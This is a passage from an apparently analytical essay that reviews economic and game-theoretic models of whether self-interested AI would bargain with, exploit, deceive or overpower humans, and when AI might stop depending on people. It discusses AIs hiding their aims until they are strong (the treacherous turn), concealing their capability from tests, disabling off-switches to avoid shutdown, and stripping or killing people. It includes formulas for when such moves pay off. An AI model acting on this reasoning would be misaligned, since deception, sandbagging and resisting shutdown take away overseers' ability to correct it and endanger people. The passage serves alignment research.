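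Barnett thinks this kind of failure is unlikely between people and AIs, but Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that it is especially likely. He considers AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly human-level. These AIs could become more powerful, because more data and computing tend to make AIs stronger, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up AI research. People would then have a reason to attack before the balance of power shifted, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI that foresaw such an attack might strike first.

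In the example, if power shifted more slowly and people's chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, they could get up to 68 units next year, and a peaceful settlement would be easy to find. Goldstein notes that, according to Fearon's later work, rational rivals may be able to avoid war through repeated bargaining if power shifts gradually. Sudden jumps in ability are therefore especially dangerous, and Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities.

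Some bargains would also themselves shift the balance of power. If people allow an AI to improve itself a little, they will face a slightly stronger opponent in the next negotiation, while an AI that accepts an off-switch will be weaker in every later one. Goldstein compares this to the dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage, so there was no stable way to share the territory.

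He adds that people and AIs could easily disagree about who would win, because nobody has fought such a war and test scores are a poor guide to military strength. A war could also be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or civilians, but AIs may have neither, so the two sides would lack obvious limits to observe.

Goldstein's argument applies mainly to the transition. He excludes AIs far stronger than people, which would lose so little in a war that they'd have no need to bargain. He also mentions research suggesting that a rising power may have less reason to demand new terms if it trades profitably with the declining one. Such trade would help restrain AIs while they still needed human work, but it would help less as that need shrank.

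Mohseni's two-period model produces a similar failure without a war. After the first period, people can halt the AI's development and keep their current bargain, or let it continue and bargain again with a more capable AI. They halt it if they expect the new bargain to be worse. In his example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. With a self-interested AI, people halted development in 65 per cent of the cases he tried even though some division would have left both sides better off than halting.

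A moderate amount of alignment made these wasteful halts more common, because a more caring AI gives people a better bargain in the first period, which leaves them with more to lose by continuing. The halts occurred in 86 per cent of cases at α = 0.8 and disappeared only when α was above about 0.995.

If the AI could commit in advance to giving people a share later, people would halt its development only when no division could make both sides better off. Mohseni advises setting up such commitments while people can still halt development, because the AI would have more bargaining power over the terms of any later commitment. But the commitment would have to bind an AI that might eventually outwit its enforcers. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on that AI caring about them. If the constraint were built into the AI itself, Mohseni would count it as a form of alignment. Legal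 rights have the same problem once people can no longer enforce them.

### Cooperation until the AI is strong

The commitment problem arises even when the AI is open about its aims. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that hides its aims. While it is weak, it cooperates with people because it understands that they would otherwise restrict it or shut it down. As it gets smarter, it may cooperate more convincingly. When it is strong enough to succeed without them, it turns on them without warning, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

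Such an AI behaves well in order to become strong, and its goal stays the same throughout. This makes its record hard to interpret. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or self-interested. An aligned AI would certainly behave well throughout its dependence, and a self-interested one would have a 95 per cent chance of doing so. After years of good behaviour, the probability that the AI is aligned would have risen only from 50 to 51 per cent.

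Tests of the AI's abilities may not help either. Suppose people would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable. Let V be what the AI gains if they let it continue, and η the chance that they notice it hiding its ability. In Mohseni's model, a capable AI hides its ability if it gives up less than (1−η)V by doing so. If V is 100 and people detect 30 per cent of attempts, it will give up as much as 70 to appear weaker than it is.

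In this model, an aligned AI would also hide its ability, because it too wants to avoid being halted, so concealment doesn't reveal whether an AI is aligned. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are uncommon enough that people let an AI continue after a reassuring test. Mohseni concludes that people should not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone, since that rule rewards concealment.

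An AI that is waiting to become independent may also stop restraining itself before then, much as Clark's owner catches his last fish just before his lease ends. If the agent in the opening example expects to need people for only five more years, it gets 246 units by over-extracting and 200 by holding back. Even a perfectly patient agent would over-extract if it expected to become independent within nine years. It would have reason to wait only if it needed people's output to become independent, because over-extracting would then delay its independence.

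### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

An AI that no longer needs people has nothing to gain from making them work. Mohseni reads Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) as arguing that it therefore has less reason to harm them. This is a fair point against the gloomier predictions. Coercive employers exploit productive workers most, but a fully independent AI would have no more interest in those workers than in anyone else.

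Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, the end of the partnership will leave people no worse off than they were before AI. An independent AI has no reason to exploit people's labour, but it would still have a reason to take their property if it wanted something they own. It could then harm them without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

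Barnett's case is strongest for an AI whose goal is easy to satisfy, because such an AI would have little use for people's farms and power stations. Mohseni accepts this if people care only about what they consume, but argues that they may also want to be able to correct the AI. If they would use that ability to change the AI's goal, even an easily satisfied AI has a reason to take that ability away.

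He gives a formula for how aligned the AI must be to accept correction. Let c be the weight people put on control, ρ the chance that they would correct the AI if they had full control, and g how fully the AI is achieving its goal, from 0 to 1. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people stay above their baseline only if

α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c)

If c is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and the AI is achieving its goal completely, its alignment must be at least 0.71. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to allow the correction. Unlike the earlier requirement, this one doesn't rise with capability or depend on insatiable goals.

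Whether an AI with insatiable goals would spare people depends on what it would give up by doing so. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be disastrous by default, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone, because people's bodies and the rest of the living world contain energy it could use. It could take this as well as the Sun's larger supply. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would probably be easier than guarding against this.

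Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the post that Soares should estimate the amounts involved. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable while industrialising might delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on preserving the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. If the AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide whether it did.

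Another commenter disputed that an AI would need to kill people for its own safety, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive. Christiano still thought an AI takeover could well involve billions of deaths, though he put the chance closer to 50 per cent than 99. His main concern was AIs at war with each other, since an AI that needed to beat a rival might be unable to wait even a few days. A weak AI might also kill people to win control.

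Soares answered that he thought an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something like humans. He doubted that this would save us, because the AI might prefer to replace us with something closer to what it liked. He said his post concerned only completely indifferent AIs.

Mohseni's formula helps explain why the two sides are so far apart. If people needed only a billionth of all resources to match their pre-AI welfare, and κ were 100, the required alignment would fall from 0.99 to less than one part in a million. Christiano's very weak preference would then be enough. If κ also rose to a billion, the requirement would rise back to about 0.73. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI's uses for resources would grow as fast as the share people need shrinks. Mohseni expects human needs for land, food and energy to shrink only up to a point.

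A self-interested agent, however, has no such preference. Growth would shrink the share of its resources needed to keep people, but wouldn't give it a reason to keep them. The agent may also lose more by sparing them than Christiano suggests. For an AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces the present value of its future gains by about 0.4 per cent, which is four million times his estimate of a billionth. His estimate suits an AI that cares how much it eventually gets but hardly cares when. Christiano lists impatience among the reasons an AI might not spare people.

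### Would an AI build something stronger than itself?

Some economists and lawyers doubt that AIs would become powerful enough to stop depending on humans. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a stronger AI would endanger a paperclip-making AI in the same way that the paperclip-making AI endangers people.

Gans uses a model called a jungle economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts out weaker than every human. To become stronger, he assumes, it must switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. That AI would soon be stronger than its maker and would use all the resources for its own goal, so the first AI could make no paperclips. The first AI therefore leaves the specialist switched off. It can safely use AIs that only do research, because they have no power to seize anything. Since it stays weak, it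 has to get its resources by trading, which can't make people worse off.

Gans considers two ways around this. First, the paperclip-maker might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gained. He argues that the specialist could never be certain it had gained enough power, so it would keep using resources to gain more. Second, the AI might improve itself directly and keep its original goal. Gans concedes that his argument would then fail, and he leaves open whether such an AI is possible. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a VoxEU column for general readers, he concludes that the greater risk is a person deliberately building an AI to seek power.

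In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) considers Gans's assumptions too strong and argues without relying on them. Training rewards an AI for achieving a goal, but the AI may learn to value something that merely accompanied the goal. For example, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

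An AI rewarded for making paperclips might similarly come to value bending metal. If it trained a stronger version of itself with the same reward, that version might discover that casting was faster and come to value casting instead. The two would then compete for metal, and the original would probably lose. So an AI could fail to align its successor even if it copied its own training goal exactly.

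Salib argues that seeing this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than aligning one. AIs would therefore recognise the risk before they could remove it, and would refuse to improve themselves. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". AIs might cooperate to sabotage human research. But people may build stronger AIs without asking the existing ones, and Salib says this would waste the opportunity.

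Some ways of gaining power avoid much of the danger. An AI could run on faster hardware, which Salib considers relatively low-risk, though he thinks it might still change the AI's priorities. It could also make exact copies of itself, but Salib replies that an AI that valued only the metal it bent itself would regard its copies as competitors. But copies would be less of a worry for an AI that wanted more bent metal, whoever bent it.

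Even if Gans and Salib are right, an AI that refuses to build a cleverer successor may still become independent of people. In Mohseni's condition, whether both sides can gain depends on the AI's independence, not its capability. An AI could become more independent by building mines, power stations and repair robots that are no cleverer than it is and don't threaten its control.

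## How patient AI agents would be

Until an AI can run its own mines and power stations, its treatment of people depends heavily on how much it values the future. Thompson expects a superintelligence with backups to be patient, giving far more weight than a mortal human would to what it can take later, because most of its existence will always lie ahead of it.

A long life does not by itself make an agent patient. An agent that lives for ever but has a discount factor of 0.5 a year puts half of its weight on the current year and 97 per cent on the first five. An agent can also be patient without living long. In the earlier example of Thompson's monopolist, an AI could either strip people of 100 units and collect 5 a year afterwards, or tax them 30 units a year. A perfectly patient AI with ten years to live would tax them for nine years and strip them in the tenth. That yields 370 units, compared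 with 145 from stripping them at the start.

### Where impatience comes from

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning. It finds that in all three, an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent's discount rate. It traces discounting to plain impatience, the risk of never collecting the reward, and changes in the standard against which the agent values the reward, such as economic growth. For an AI that takes things from people, the standard that matters most is how much those things could earn elsewhere.

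Let d be the yearly rate at which an AI discounts the future simply because it comes later, h the yearly chance that somebody shuts the AI down, and r the yearly return on whatever it invests. If the AI would use a unit of tax as soon as it took it, a unit next year is worth (1−h)/(1+d) today. The factor 1−h is included because the AI might be shut down before collecting it. If the AI would invest the unit instead, a unit next year is worth 1/(1+r) today. The chance of shutdown doesn't affect this value, because an AI that was shut down would lose its investments as well as its tax.

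The AI will choose the better use, so its effective discount factor is the smaller of these two values. With the invented payoffs above, it taxes people if this factor is at least 0.74 and strips them if it is lower.

| Type of AI | Preference for the present, d | Chance of shutdown, h | Return, r | Effective discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, with ordinary returns | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0.95 | Taxes |
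| Facing likely shutdown | 0% | 50% | 5% | 0.50 | Strips |
| Secure, with high returns | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.71 | Strips |
| Slightly impatient and at some risk | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.73 | Strips |

The AI facing likely shutdown has no preference for the present. It strips people because stripping is worth 105 units to it and the tax is worth only 60. The secure AI with high returns would also strip them even though it could live forever, and so would any AI that could earn more than about 36 per cent a year.

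If a rival might drive the AI out of its territory but could not affect its investments, the AI's discount factor would be (1−h)/(1+r). With a 20 per cent risk of being driven out (h) and a 20 per cent return on investments (r), the factor would be 0.67, although neither alone would lower it that far.

### What a backup protects against

Backups protect an AI from broken hardware, but not from an owner who decides to stop running it, because a copy in storage can't collect tax or make paperclips. An AI with no other reason to be impatient would keep taxing people only if its yearly chance of shutdown were below about 26 per cent.

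Developers replace today's models quickly. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, covers language models released between May 2024 and November 2025. In those eighteen months Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and it had retired the first before the researchers ran one of their follow-up experiments. An AI that expected to lose its position this quickly would face a yearly risk far above 26 per cent.

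Replacement matters less to an AI whose successor shares its goal. If an AI only wants more paperclips, it has no reason to care which system collects the zinc, so it can count what its successor collects as its own, and its own chance of survival no longer affects its choice. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of replacement each year would still tax people if it gave each successor at least a 47 per cent chance of sharing its goal. But it could not assume even that chance if Salib is right that training with the same reward can produce a different goal.

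An AI might also be unsure how much danger it is in, which would make it more patient. Tannira and Bettencourt show that when an agent doesn't know its risk, its average discount rate falls over longer delays. The longer it survives, the more likely it is that its risk was low to begin with.

For example, suppose two AIs each discount the future at 5 per cent a year and each face a 25 per cent chance of shutdown in the first year. One knows that the risk will stay at 25 per cent. It strips people, because the tax is worth 105 units to it and stripping is worth about 113. The other thinks it is equally likely to face no risk or a 50 per cent risk every year. The tax is worth 344 units to this AI and stripping is worth 152, so it taxes people instead.

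Thompson's contrast between mortal people and digital systems also overstates how much death explains impatience. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals. Other causes, such as volatile rewards and closeness to subsistence, could also affect an AI. An AI that could barely pay for its computing might exploit people to keep running for another month, even if it cared about the distant future.

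Developers can also make agents impatient. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, developers choose how heavily to discount future rewards, mostly for computational convenience. They have a commercial reason to discount less, since agents that do so can perform much better on complex tasks. This incentive favours Thompson's prediction, although a trained agent need not discount the future at the rate used in its training.

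### What the takings could earn

A return of 36 per cent a year would be exceptional today. Growth theory gives an idea of how much the economy would have to change for it to become normal. In a standard model that Tannira and Bettencourt describe, the return on capital after depreciation is

preference for the present + η × growth of consumption

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If people prefer the present at 1 per cent a year and consumption grows at 3 per cent, the return is 4 per cent when η is 1 and 7 per cent when η is 2. For the return to reach 36 per cent, consumption would have to grow by 35 per cent a year when η is 1, or by 17.5 per cent when η is 2. The economy would then double every two to four years.

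A single AI could pass the threshold without such a boom if its own investments did better than everyone else's. An investment returning 36 per cent a year doubles in about two years and three months. If an AI had a robot factory that could build a copy of itself faster than that, from materials already on hand, the AI would gain more by taking people's assets and building factories.

Returns this high would presumably fall as the AI ran short of land or energy, but they might last long enough to make stripping people worthwhile. If the AI could earn 50 per cent a year for eight years and 5 per cent from then on, it would strip people at the start. If the high returns lasted only seven years, it would tax people instead. People would therefore be in most danger early in a period of rapid growth, when the AI could earn the highest return on the steel and electricity it took.

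### When a patient AI would fight for control

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models when a self-interested AI would rather overthrow human control than risk shutdown. In this model, patience works against people, whereas in the discussion so far it has worked in their favour.

The AI receives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, and discounts each later step by γ. While people remain in control, they shut it down with probability p at each step. The AI can confront them, for example by disabling its off-switch or seizing power. If it does, it loses C and that step's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards.

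An AI that cooperates can expect 1/(1 − γ(1−p)), because each further step counts only if it is still running. An AI that confronts people gets γ/(1−γ) − C. It therefore gains by confronting them if

C < γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−p))

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, since over time that risk takes away about half of the total reward it could earn. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, would give up only 3.74 steps' worth, even to remove a 10 per cent risk. With γ at 0.5, the AI wouldn't confront people even if confrontation carried no penalty and the chance of shutdown were 50 per cent at every step.

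How patient the first AI is depends on the length of a step, which Saklakov does not specify. If a step is a year, an agent with a γ of 0.99 is very patient, but with daily steps it values a reward a year away at less than 3 per cent of the same reward now.

Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove the off-switch, especially if it is patient. This conclusion depends largely on his assumptions that confrontation always succeeds and that the AI keeps earning its full reward afterwards. The AI in his model therefore doesn't depend on people at all.

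Suppose instead that the AI would keep only part of its reward without people's cooperation. In the first example, even if it lost no reward by fighting, the AI would confront people only if it could keep at least 51 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, would get nothing if it lost, and had to give up 10 steps' worth of reward to make the attempt, it would need to keep at least 68 per cent. Dependence can therefore restrain even a very patient AI, provided the AI couldn't force people to keep working after it won.

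People can also reduce the incentive by making shutdown rarer. If p fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the most the AI would give up to escape human control would fall from about 49 steps' worth to 8. But Saklakov argues that if people know the AI would gain, or at least lose nothing, by confronting them, they will shut it down first, so no stable peace exists.

### Building AIs with short horizons

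If patience makes AIs want to escape human control, developers could build impatient ones. Thompson cites Joseph Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley as suggesting that AIs with short-term interests would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI that cares little about the future has little reason to leave people anything.

The two sides are considering AIs at different stages. An AI usually has to invest before it becomes powerful enough to take what people own. If gaining control took ten years, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 a year would value that control at about a thousandth of what it would eventually be worth, and probably wouldn't try. Thompson's warning applies to an AI that already has the power, perhaps because people put it in charge of an army or because taking over had come to require little time and few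 resources.

An AI with an intermediate level of patience might avoid both dangers. Suppose that a step is a year, that people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting the AI down each year, and that it loses nothing by confronting them. Saklakov's formula implies that it fights for control if γ is above 0.91. Thompson's payoffs imply that it strips people if γ is below about 0.74, so it does neither between those values.

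The gap disappears if the yearly chance of shutdown rises to 10 per cent. The AI then fights if γ is above 0.76, while any AI that stayed under human control would strip people if γ were below 0.82. If fighting meant losing three years' reward, there would again be a gap, between 0.82 and 0.89. A designer would have to get γ into this narrow range without knowing any of the numbers exactly.

Thornley's *Shutdownable agents through POST-agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. This is a more specific change than giving them a short horizon. Such an agent would see no gain in running for longer, so it would have no reason to give anything up to prevent its own shutdown. It could still plan carefully for however long it did run. If the training worked on a powerful AI, people could have an agent that accepted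 shutdown but still cared about what happened next year.

### How language models choose between sooner and later

Researchers have begun to ask language models the standard questions used to measure human patience. *EconEvals* asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options half the time.

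The interest rates that best fitted the models' choices ranged from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.96 and 0.90, so all 16 models would pass the 0.74 threshold. Most models chose consistently, and changing the user's name made almost no difference in a further test of six models.

But the models were choosing for somebody else, and these rates are close to what an ordinary investor might expect, so the models may just have been giving sensible financial advice. When the researchers specified the user's interest rate, every model they tested applied it correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. A single instruction could therefore replace the patience a model had shown before. *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates would carry over to other settings.

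Results from other experiments are more mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. Most of them, including several that reason before answering, showed no consistent pattern of discounting. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Goli and Singh found language models less patient than humans.

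Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite. On a standard 27-question test, models had discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. The test values money D days away at 1/(1+kD) of its face value, where k is the discount rate, which was about 0.013 for people. The models' rates imply that money a year away is worth between 39 and 63 per cent as much as money today, which is still much less patient than the choices in *EconEvals*. The test uses small sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones.

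The same researchers tested whether models could account for a deadline. They gave 30 models 960 investment prompts offering either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the user needed the money within one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model that they studied in detail, chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Only frontier models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude family, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Among these, the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Thompson's argument depends on an AI being able to connect what it takes now with what it will lose later, and weaker models do this unreliably.

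Outsiders can also change how patient a model appears. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity and raised the odds that it would favour a long-term option over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect by changing only the prompt. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Models that reasoned correctly about time also favoured the future when they made decisions as AIs in their own right, which is closer to what Thompson has in mind.

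A model that chooses $120 next year over $100 today doesn't have to wait for the money, so its answer may be weak evidence of how it would behave with something at stake. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that they picked the short version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

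Both experiments suggest that a model's answers about money are weak evidence of how it would treat people it relied on, though neither measured patience. A better test would give an agent a resource that recovers slowly, let it keep whatever it took, and measure how much it left.

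## How long AI will need people, and which people

Even a very patient self-interested AI has a reason to look after people only while it needs them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a way to tell when that need would end. AI would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the AI systems of the day could keep copying themselves indefinitely, using the chips, factories and robots they already had. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI clearly lacked the abilities this would take, but she thought it more likely than not that AI would have them within ten years.

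### What people supply

An AI that lost its human suppliers would probably run out of electricity first. People run the power grid and replace its countless parts when they break, according to an essay from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Chips would last longer. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of AI's computing, work for about five to seven years, according to the same essay. If each chip lasted six years and the AI's chips were evenly spread in age when production stopped, half would still work three years later. So the AI would have some time to replace its chip-makers, but much less to replace its power engineers.

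Chip-making would be very hard for AI to take over. Its supply chain is among the most complicated ever created, with only a few companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, and they pass it on through apprenticeship. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, debate how much this matters. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

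Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating scarce workers' jobs is profitable. More capable AIs might also learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by reading about it, doing it badly and improving. AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes their chips, so the incentive to expand chip production is strong. But Lee suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that the remaining workers are there to deal with malfunctions. If he is right, their jobs would be the hardest to automate.

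Building and repairing data centres, mines and power stations takes physical labour as well as knowledge. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work eventually. She estimates that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though these are not yet very useful. She thinks the main problem is their control software. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too, because robot hands lack a human sense of touch and robots need frequent repairs. He also doubts that machines spread quickly once they work. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus, and although they worked well, they still aren't everywhere.

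Robots' durability matters as much as the number that factories produce. Factories that make 10 million robots a year can keep 100 million at work if each lasts ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasts a week.

AI also needs money, but mainly to pay people. An AI whose own robots dug its quartz and made its chips would have nobody to pay, so its need for money would end along with its need for human workers.

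### AI agents that hire people

AI agents can already pay people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets them search for workers by skill, place and price, post a task, and pay once they have seen proof that it is done. The tasks include checking that a shop exists and watering a tree.

Far more people signed up to work on the site than AI agents signed up to hire them. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported early figures of more than 160,000 people and 81 AI agents, or about 2,000 people per agent. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 workers. Software had posted 99 of them through the site's automated channels, but people can use those channels too, so an AI didn't necessarily decide to post them. Only 37 listings were marked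 "completed", and 35 of those recorded no hired worker.

Other reports suggest there was little real work. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, people wrote some of the requests themselves, and some of the tasks were nonsense that probably served to feed the hype. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered himself at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. Every task he tried turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups.

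RentAHuman's founder claims on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator that RentAHuman had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't include the number of completed tasks.

The service shows that an AI can hire a stranger, but there is little sign that AIs rely on people hired this way. The people they do rely on, such as chip engineers and grid operators, work for ordinary employers.

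RentAHuman also illustrates how AI depends on people's legal standing. A lawyer who signed up for the site points out in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract with a worker must belong to whoever built the agent, owns the account or runs the platform. He also found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which are open only to people and organisations that banks accept. Cryptocurrency could bypass the banks, but only 13 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected were priced in it.

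This legal dependence might end without any new law. The JURIST article describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. A company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares, leaving it with no owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this, and that outsiders would hardly notice the change. An AI running such a company could own property and sign contracts in the company's name.

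### Would killing everyone be suicide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The AI Impacts essay replies that both sides can lose a war, because an AI that killed everyone today would destroy the supply chain that keeps it running.

The essay grants that the AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself, but argues that it couldn't be confident of this without practising. If it killed people first, its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since people have good hands and still find these skills hard to learn. But practice would be easy to notice, because people are much more likely to spot an AI running a chip factory or its own power grid than to realise that it is lying about its aims. The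 AI could also enslave or persuade the people who have the skills until it acquired those skills itself. It would then have to control all the relevant specialists in many countries, which the essay considers harder than persuading a small, selected group.

The point about practice is weaker if people want AI to learn these jobs. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of their equipment to race to automate their work as soon as they can. An AI would then practice openly, at its owners' expense. A reader of *The AI apocalypse myth*, a forum post that also calls killing humanity suicidal for AI, compares this to Uber. The company needed human drivers while it was trying to develop driverless cars, and the drivers kept working for it anyway.

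Another objection is that an AI might not care whether it survives. According to the essay, the usual argument for why an AI would kill people assumes it has long-term goals, and it would need to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals has less reason to care about surviving, but also less reason to seize the world's resources. The essay notes that the danger doesn't disappear, since some people kill others and then themselves.

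This answer covers the very long term and the very short term but not the years in between. Suppose an AI wants to finish one calculation that would take two years using every chip on Earth. Most of those chips would still work by then, and the AI would have no use for them afterwards. If it could keep the power on for that long, it could kill the chip engineers without losing anything it wanted.

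One reader of the essay agreed that an AI would need people for some time after it began to seek power, but said the useful question was how long. He thought the essay exaggerated the difficulties because it did not cover how an AI might solve them. An AI might, for example, stockpile spare parts, or keep a few thousand engineers alive and let everyone else die.

### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

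Forecasts of when AI could maintain and expand its own hardware differ by decades.

| Forecast | When AI could do without people | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Possibly within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 | AI becomes much more intelligent, and its industry automates physical work within a couple of years of being able to |
| Lee | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never | Robots need something close to human hands and durability, and physical industries grow slowly |

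They disagree partly about how many robots AI would need. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion robots. If factories made 10,000 useful robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, and none wore out, there would be 5 million after nine years. Reaching 100 million would take about 13 years, and a billion nearly 17. So even if they agreed on the growth rate, Cotra's forecast could be right if AI needs millions of robots but wrong if it needs a billion. Lee also thinks this growth has not started, because nobody has yet built a robot with the necessary abilities. Once someone does, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach the numbers he has in mind.

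Cotra's forecast rests only partly on humanoid robots. A very intelligent AI might direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find a solution, but thinks it might take decades.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* falls between these views, though its timeline starts only when AI can operate robots as well as people can. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In its forecast, robot production takes three to five years to use up the spare capacity of existing industry. By then the robots could do a significant portion of the work people do. If the robots' own industry then doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

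People might become more useful to AI shortly before robots replace them. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that industry will grow first through AI directing human workers, which it argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that need no people would come later. The first stage would give workers more bargaining power, but their work would also help build the robots that replace them.

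How long an AI expects to need people affects how it treats them. Even if the agent in the opening example were perfectly patient, it would over-extract if it expected to become independent within nine years. If it expected to need people for fifty years, it would get 597 units by over-extracting and 2,000 by holding back. An AI that agreed with Lee would therefore have a strong reason for restraint, while one that agreed with Cotra would be close to the nine-year point, where that reason disappears.

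An AI may also be able to do without people before it can match what it achieves with their help. Suppose it would keep only 10 per cent of its productivity if people stopped working for it, so that its dependence by Mohseni's measure is 0.9. If it could then double its capacity every year, it would recover completely in under three and a half years. Even such high dependence may therefore give people little protection from an AI that expects to last for centuries, because the delay would be short by comparison.

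In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that AIs could plausibly rule the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs still lacked. Depending on workers at that stage would give the AIs a reason to keep those workers alive, but not to leave them free.

### How few people might be enough

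An AI that depends on humans may need only some of them. In their debate, Cotra and Lee consider a world in which AI does all the thinking and people do only the physical work that robots can't. The workers wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people accepted it, though he hopes they wouldn't.

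Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is spread across so many places. A robot may do 99 per cent of the work in a Chilean mine, but somebody has to be at that mine for the remaining 1 per cent. The same is true of climbing telephone poles or crawling under buildings to connect cables.

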